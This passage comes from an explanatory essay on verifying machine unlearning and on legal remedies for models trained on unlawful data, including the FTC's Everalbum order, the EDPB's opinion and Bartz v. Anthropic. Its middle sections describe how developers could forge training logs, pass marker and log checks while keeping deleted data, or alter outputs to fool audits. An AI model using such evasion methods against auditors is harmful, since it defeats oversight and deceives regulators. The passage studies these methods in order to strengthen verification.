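Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an auditor on this principle. In each run, it randomly chooses which candidate batches to include in the training data. The developer's procedure trains on the chosen batches and then unlearns them. The auditor then guesses from the finished model which batches it had chosen. If unlearning works, the guesses should be about as accurate as coin flips. The more accurate they are, the larger ε must be.

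The table gives the smallest ε consistent with the results at 95% confidence, for a small image classifier and a small model trained on Shakespeare. In the image tests, the data to forget was a random tenth of the training set.

| Unlearning method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the weights using the Hessian | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Continue training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
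| Increase the loss on the forgotten data, then train on the rest | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Certified method that limits the weights and adds noise | About 0 | Not tested |

The first method comes with a proof, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. A certificate can therefore be mathematically correct and still not apply to the model in question. The third method seems to have failed on images and succeeded on Shakespeare, so the bank can't rely on someone else's good result with it.

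The certified method's result is hard to interpret because the audit gave a figure of about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the method to guarantee only ε = 100,000, which is effectively no guarantee. The method may remove data far better than its proof requires, or the audit may miss what remains. On simpler problems, where the mathematics is easier to analyze, the audit's figure came much closer to the guaranteed one.

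Passing an audit doesn't prove removal, because the guarantee covers every possible test and an auditor can run only some of them. An audit can establish a lower bound on ε, such as 10, but not an upper bound. It also tests a procedure by running it many times, so it can't show whether the bank followed that procedure for the model that advises the trader. Even a perfect result covers only the documents in the forget set, not others about the same deal.

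### Can the weights prove deletion?

If statistical tests on a model are inconclusive, perhaps an expert with full access to the weights could settle the matter. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this is impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose we say that a model has unlearned a record if training without the record could have produced its weights.
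2. Training changes the weights in small steps. Each step depends on the current weights and the average gradient of a small batch of examples.
3. Two different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same.
4. A developer could therefore replace every batch that contains the record with one that doesn't, and each step would still lead to the same weights.
5. So the same final weights can arise both with and without the record.

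If training with or without the information can produce the same weights, the original model already counts as unlearned, and the developer can satisfy the definition of unlearning by doing nothing. An expert can't use the weights to prove deletion, because they would be the same whether or not the developer had removed the information.

The third step is easy to check in the one-weight model that predicts a mean. Its gradient for a number x is θ − x. If θ is 5, a batch of 2 and 10 has gradients of 3 and −5, which average −1. A batch of 4 and 8 has gradients of 1 and −3, which also average −1, so both batches move the weight by the same amount. A developer who has to delete the 10 could claim to have trained on 4 and 8 instead.

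Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle with borrowed bricks. When a friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints it to look like another friend's and pretends never to have used it.

The argument depends on the word "could" in the first premise. A model trained without the memo could in principle end up with weights that recite it, but this is so unlikely that nobody would believe it had happened. The weights can therefore be excellent evidence that a document is still there. The argument is much stronger against a claim of deletion, because clean-looking weights don't show how the developer got them.

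The (ε, δ) definition avoids the first premise because it compares how likely each outcome is, not whether it is possible. But those probabilities are properties of the procedure, so nobody can determine them from one finished model. Thudi and colleagues also conclude that a developer can only prove that it followed a suitable procedure, and that somebody else has to be able to check this.

### Forged training histories

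One way to make a procedure checkable is for the developer to keep a log of weights saved during training and the batches used between them. A verifier picks some steps, repeats them and checks that the results match. However, Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could forge the log by swapping batches in the same way, without retraining anything.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that such forgeries are usually easy to catch. Honest repetitions of a training step don't match perfectly either, because computers round off numbers and may add them in a different order each time. A forged step can therefore pass as honest only if its mismatch looks like ordinary rounding error. In tests on four small models, rounding produced a mismatch of at most about one millionth at standard precision. When a forger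 had to replace a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times as large.

The reply is weaker when the forger needs to replace only one example in a large batch. The mismatch then varied a lot, and at the lowest precision Suliman and colleagues tested, it was sometimes no larger than rounding error. Developers often train large language models at that precision with very large batches. One memo would be a tiny part of such a batch, so the bank's case may be among the hardest to check. The largest model in these tests had fewer than six million weights, so the comfortable margins may not carry over to large language models.

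Some researchers want verifiers to accept only exact matches. Suliman and colleagues got them by using the same hardware and software and turning off an optimization that changes the order of additions. An honest developer would fail this test if the hardware differed. One type of chip repeated its own steps to within about one hundred-millionth, but the mismatch between it and another type could be a hundred times as large.

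A perfect match also can't reveal every kind of cheating. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a dishonest developer can pass checks based on logs and on planted markers while keeping much of what the model learned from the deleted data. A regulator can make this harder by randomly choosing the order of the training data instead of letting the developer choose it.

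### Markers and before-and-after comparisons

A data owner who can't get a log might plant a marker, ask the developer to delete the marked data, and then check whether the model still responds to the marker. But owners seldom know in advance which data they will want to delete, and the marker's effect on the model may disappear before that of the other data. *TAPE* (Weiqi Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on images of handwritten digits in which the model stopped responding to the markers but still classified about 80% of the genuine deleted images correctly. The model did about as well on images it had never seen, so this accuracy doesn't prove that it remembered the deleted ones. The test does show that a model's failure to respond to a marker is poor evidence about whether the unmarked data has been removed.

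TAPE instead compares the model's answers before and after unlearning, and tries to reconstruct the deleted data from the differences. A good reconstruction suggests that the developer removed a lot. TAPE took between a 75th and about a fifth of the time that planting markers did, because nobody had to interfere with the original training.

Both approaches rely on the answers that the developer's system returns. A developer can change its system's answers about the deleted data without changing what the model has learned. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built systems of this kind and fooled tests of the model's outputs about 97% of the time.

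One verification method compares the intermediate results that the original and unlearned models compute for the deleted data, and checks whether these have changed more than the results for similar data that the developer kept. In two sets of tests on image models, its verdicts were correct 98.9% and 94.9% of the time, and it rejected more than 99% of fake unlearning claims. The verifier doesn't need the weights or the training log, but needs access to both models and has to trust that the developer has submitted the real ones.

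Zhou and colleagues' main tests removed a tenth of the training data or a whole category of images. Removing one memo among a million may change the model too little to measure. If the memo never affected the model, retraining without it would produce no specific change, and a test based on detecting change might wrongly suggest that the bank hadn't removed the memo.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for language models and found none that met four aims at once: forgetting the data, keeping the model useful, resisting membership inference, and giving users evidence of deletion. The last two aims conflict because clear evidence that the model has forgotten a document also reveals that the document was once in the training data. The paper proposes building in a difference between how the model treats deleted and retained data, which auditors can measure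 but which is hidden from ordinary users.

The signal worked well in tests. However, a model that had never seen the memo would treat it like any other unfamiliar document and would not produce the signal. The signal is therefore better evidence that the developer ran the unlearning procedure than that the resulting model matches one that was never trained on the memo.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography lets a verifier check a developer's procedure without seeing the developer's private data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the developer to a file's exact contents without revealing them. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the verifier check that a computation on the committed files was correct without learning anything else about them.

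*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that can prove that a model came from the committed data, that the developer carried out an unlearning request, and that a given record is no longer in the dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does something similar for fine-tuning. If the developer swaps in a forbidden document or skips a step, the proof fails, except with negligible probability. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defenses against forged training histories.

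These proofs require much less trust in the developer, but they are very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image model. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. According to the paper, proving the whole training process is impractical for large language models with current techniques.

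Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove only how well its finished model predicts test passages. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the passages, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A regulator could use this to learn the model's true loss on the memo without receiving the weights. But that loss would only be the input to a membership test, so the result would have all the weaknesses of such tests and would not show what data the bank had trained on.

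A full proof of training can show that one exact file was absent from the committed data, but not that every email repeating the secret was absent too. A valid proof of unlearning doesn't show that the developer destroyed the old model. *ZK-APEX* (2025) states that a copy from before the unlearning may remain on the device.

Special hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. A protected part of the processor runs the training and signs a statement of what it did. The verifier then has to trust the company that made the chip.

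The table compares what each kind of evidence assumes and costs.

| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | The developer treats marked and unmarked data alike | Someone must plant them before training |
| Comparison of outputs | The answers come from the real models, unaltered | Low, if the verifier can query both versions |
| Comparison of internal results | The developer submits the models it actually uses | Special access to both models |
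| Training log | The log is genuine and the developer did not choose the batches to preserve the data | Storing copies of the weights and repeating steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed files are complete and the proof covers the right procedure | Impractical for full training of large language models |
| Protected hardware | The chip maker and its security | Training on suitable machines |

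### What the bank could show a regulator

The bank's best option is to give the regulator the original model, the remaining documents and the training program, and let the regulator repeat the fine-tuning. This is fairly simple because the bank only fine-tuned its model. The regulator can choose the random order of the documents, so it needn't trust the bank's log or judge the bank's weights. It can then compare its own model's answers with those of the model the trader uses, or require the bank to use the regulator's model.

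The regulator would still have to search the remaining documents for other traces of the deal. If a court placed a burden of proof like the one in *Kastigar* on the bank, this search would probably be the hardest part of the case.

The original model is a bigger problem if the bank got it from another company. Repeating the fine-tuning shows what the bank added, but not what was there before. If news of the takeover had leaked onto a website that the other company used for training, the secret could be in the model even if the bank had made no mistakes. To rule that out, the bank would need the other company's training records, or a model whose training ended before anyone at A had thought of buying B.

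The regulator also needs to know that the trader isn't still using the old model. The bank could publish a commitment to the new weights and have its system record which version produced each answer. It would have to delete or seal the old weights. Sealing them has the advantage of preserving the old model, which an expert may later need to find out whether the memo affected its advice.

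## What the law orders when a model was trained unlawfully

Once a regulator has established that a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, the regulator or a court can make the company destroy the model, let the company use it on certain conditions, or make the company pay for the past wrong and leave the model alone. US consumer protection law, European privacy law and US copyright law have each produced one of these responses, and they differ on whether unlawful training taints everything the model writes afterwards.

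### Deleting the model

In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people had deactivated their accounts. The company had used some of its users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The settlement made it delete the photos it should not have kept and its "Affected Work Product". *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data* (Sudentas, 2021) quotes the definition of that term: "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users.

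The words "in part" make the order very broad. The FTC only had to show that users' biometric information went into developing a model, not that it changed anything the model did. A model developed from a million properly licensed photos and one photo from an Ever user would also have to be deleted.

The FTC reasoned that deleting only the photos would let the company keep what it had gained from them. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. JOLT Digest recounts that Chopra contrasted this with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept their algorithms. Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued that a company should not profit from data it collected illegally or from any algorithm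 it developed with that data. Mintz (2024) reports that she based the FTC's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation".

A deletion order has the same effect as ruling every later output tainted, because no model is left to produce one. The FTC ordered deletion to take away the gain from unlawful training, including whatever the model does well. It did not find that each output would be unreliable or would reveal someone's face.

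Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* dates it to 2019, when the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Skadden (2021) calls Everalbum the first case to require the deletion of machine-learning models. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, pay $1.5 million and delete data it had allegedly collected unlawfully from children under 13. WW also had to delete any algorithms derived from that data (Kohne, *FTC Orders Company To Delete Algorithms*).

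Similar terms became common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* lists settlements with General Motors and Amazon among those requiring the deletion of data or algorithms. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* criticizes regulators and litigants for now also seeking deletion when the harm comes from how a company uses a model rather than how it built the model. In such cases the training data may have been lawful, and a ban on the harmful use might be enough.

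The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. In 2026 it settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data practices. Law360 reports that the settlement forbids them to misrepresent those practices but requires no payment or deletion. The day the FTC released the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem." The FTC had also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, because the order burdened AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. The Rytr case did not concern unlawful training data, so it is better evidence of the FTC's general attitude than of its position on deletion.

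Little is publicly known about whether companies complied. Everalbum's order imposed reporting and compliance duties for twenty years. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* notes that the World Privacy Forum asked for public compliance reports and more precise technical definitions. Both would have made compliance easier to judge. Suppose a company uses its model to label a million new photos before deleting it, then trains a replacement on those labels. The replacement has never processed users' photos, but much of its ability comes from them. It is debatable whether the company developed it "in part" from users' biometric information, and the weights alone can't prove that the company built it independently.

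### Allowing the model on conditions

European privacy regulators can also order a company to delete a model, but this is one of several options in the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024. A regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or make it erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and the Board tells regulators to consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

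The opinion then addresses whether unlawful training makes it unlawful to use the finished model. If a dating service trains a model on its customers' profiles without a legal basis, for example, the answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is running it.

If the model contains personal data and the dating service runs it, regulators have to decide case by case whether that is lawful. They consider whether training the model and running it serve separate purposes. The service might rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its reasons. In that case, the unlawful training counts against the service, partly because customers may not expect it to use their profiles this way. If a regulator orders the service to delete the profiles, the service can't keep processing them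 through the model.

If the dating service sells the model to another company, the buyer has its own duty to check and can't safely rely on the seller's assurance without making inquiries. It should ask where the data came from, including whether it came from a breach, and whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

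The outcome is different if the dating service anonymizes the model before anyone uses it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. If users then type personal data into the model, the GDPR covers that new data, but the earlier violation doesn't make processing it unlawful. Regulators can still penalize the original training.

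In the EDPB's view, unlawful training may make it unlawful to run a model that retains personal data, but not an anonymous model, even if the anonymous model would be much worse without the unlawfully used profiles.

This makes the test for anonymity very important. The company must show that the model is very unlikely to reveal personal data about people in its training set, whether through deliberate extraction or by accident in response to an ordinary question. The opinion requires both chances to be "insignificant", taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, but gives no number. Failed extraction attempts can't show that either chance is zero, and if each of a million users had even a 0.05% chance of seeing a certain profile, about 500 would see it. A regulator would need tests of many prompts and details of how the company trained the model.

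The EDPB's test is easier to meet than a requirement to prove that the profiles had no influence. The dating model might have learned from the profiles how people flirt, without storing anything about a particular person. Under Slaughter's principle, the company should lose that gain. The EDPB thinks privacy law does not prohibit operating an anonymous model, although a fine for the original violation could still take away some of the profit.

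National law may be stricter. The opinion mentions an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in violation of data protection law.

Later guidance takes the same approach. EDPB (2025) repeated in slides for an April webinar that unlawful development could affect the lawfulness of deployment unless the developer has properly anonymized the model. In February 2025 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, issued recommendations on the related question of what developers should do when someone asks them to erase data from a model. The CNIL favors retraining where it is proportionate, but accepts effective output filters where it is not. A filter may protect the person from disclosure, but it leaves the information in the weights.

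### Paying for the past and keeping the model

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It stored both kinds of copies in a central library and picked books from it to train language models. Three authors sued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately:

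| What Anthropic did | Was it fair use? |
|---|---|
| Trained language models on the books | Yes, because the use was "exceedingly transformative" |
| Replaced purchased books with scans | Yes, because each scan replaced a copy it had paid for |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | No |

Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the finished models contained compressed copies of the books. He still found the training to be fair use, so in his view a model could contain a copy without infringing. The Munich court ruled differently on song lyrics, but the authors in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text. Alsup noted that they could bring a different case if it ever did.

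Alsup also wrote that it would be "unthinkable" to charge readers each time they recalled a book or drew on it to write something new. On this view, the books Claude was trained on do not taint its ordinary answers. But the lawful training did not excuse the piracy. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training and immediately threw it away. He did not have to decide that point, because Anthropic had kept its copies.

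The parties settled before trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 books eventually covered. The agreement deals with files, models and outputs differently:

- **Files:** Anthropic must destroy the books it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. It may keep the scans of books it bought.
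- **Models:** Anthropic does not have to delete or retrain any model. The authors give up their claims over past training on the listed books, but the agreement is not a licence for future training.
- **Outputs:** The authors keep all claims about what the models write, whether past or future. They also keep claims about anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025.

One objecting class member asked the court to order the deletion of AI models, and another asked it to ban training on scanned books. On July 20, the court overruled these objections in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), saying that the requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The court also cited Anthropic's statement that the training data for its commercially released language models included no part of the two pirate libraries.

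That statement covers only Anthropic's commercial models and doesn't mention Books3, a third pirated collection. Alsup had found that Anthropic used parts of all three collections to train various language models. His finding and Anthropic's statement can both be true if the models trained on the two libraries were never released. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet listing the training data for various models, then took it back, and the dispute over it was still pending when Alsup ruled. So the public doesn't have the records needed to check Anthropic's statement.

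The settlement also doesn't make it easy for the public to verify that the files are destroyed. Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers within 30 days of final judgment, but it may keep files that the law or a court order requires it to preserve. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Anthropic might have to keep the pirated books because they could be evidence in those cases. In August 2026 three law firms filed two appeals over legal fees, and a class member appealed over the settlement itself.

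The $1.5 billion settlement is far more than the books would have cost in a shop. US law lets courts award set amounts per work without proof of loss, usually from $750 up to $150,000 for willful infringement. For all the listed books, that would be about $362 million to $72 billion, so the settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Anthropic keeps its models, which were already bringing in over $1 billion a year, according to Alsup's order.

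### Copyright orders that reach models

US copyright law allows more drastic remedies. After finding infringement, a court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that someone could use to reproduce them. The New York Times asked for the destruction of models trained on its work when it sued OpenAI in 2023. The statute's wording arguably covers a model that can print a whole book from a short prompt, but it applies less clearly to a model that can't reproduce any of the plaintiff's work.

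On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), who writes for a copyright owners' group, expects the reasoning to reach further. But the case is a poor guide to whether courts will order companies to destroy models, because Ross had already gone out of business.

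The Munich court's order that OpenAI stop storing song lyrics in Germany comes closer to an order against the models themselves, because the court had found the lyrics in their weights. But OpenAI might comply by removing the lyrics from the weights or by running the models outside Germany, so the order doesn't necessarily require destroying the models. It covers only nine songs and doesn't restrict the models' other answers.

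### What would be proportionate for one memo?

A court could apply any of the three approaches to the bank's model, even though the takeover memo is neither a photo from the Ever app nor a pirated novel and contains little personal data.

| Approach | What happens to the model | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, as in Everalbum | The bank deletes the fine-tuned model | The original model and its other documents |
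| Conditions, as in the EDPB's opinion | The bank may use the model if it shows that nobody can recover the secret from it | Anything useful the model learned from the memo |
| Payment, as in *Bartz* | The bank deletes its stored copies of the memo and continues to use the model | The model, with whatever it retains of the memo |

The main objection to deletion is that its cost depends on when the forbidden document entered training rather than on how serious the wrong was. The bank can return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without the memo. If that costs $200,000, deletion is a modest penalty, even when only one document in a million was forbidden. If the memo had leaked onto the web and into the first round of training for a commercial model that cost $100 million, the same order would cost its developer 500 times as much, even though the document was the same and the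 developer was probably less to blame. Deletion also punishes customers who did nothing wrong.

Supporters of deletion can answer that without it there is often no effective remedy, because it is very hard to prove that one document influenced a model, and the company usually holds the evidence. If a company chooses to take data it has no right to, that uncertainty should count against it. This argument is strong against Everalbum, which the FTC accused of deceiving its users, and against anyone who knowingly trains on stolen secrets. It is much weaker against a bank whose filter caught 400 deal memos and missed one.

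A payment is easier to adjust to the wrong, but the amount is hard to set. Suppose the model earns the bank $5 million a year. If every document contributed equally, the memo's share would be $5. That is too little if the trader made $100,000 by buying 10,000 shares of B at $30 and selling them at $40. The SEC could make the bank repay the profit and seek a penalty of up to three times as much, for a total of up to $400,000. But if the bank expects to be caught only one time in ten, its expected cost is at most $40,000, so breaking the rule is still profitable. The total would have to exceed $1 million to make it unprofitable. Payment also leaves the secret in the model, where it may affect the next trade.

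Conditions deal with that risk more directly, but the EDPB's would not be enough here. The bank might show that nobody can extract the buyer's name from the model, while the memo still makes the model favor B's shares. For inside information, the condition should cover the model's advice as well as disclosure of the secret. The bank could keep using the model for other work, but not for advice on B or related companies until it has retrained the model without the deal documents.

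American trade secret law similarly lets a court forbid a company to use a secret for as long as needed to remove the head start the company gained from it. For the takeover memo, this period could be short, because the main secret loses its value when A announces the deal. A temporary ban on using the model to advise on those shares would cost the bank much less than deletion and, unlike a fine, would protect other investors before the announcement. A temporary ban would not protect the dating service's customer, whose profile will still be private in ten years.
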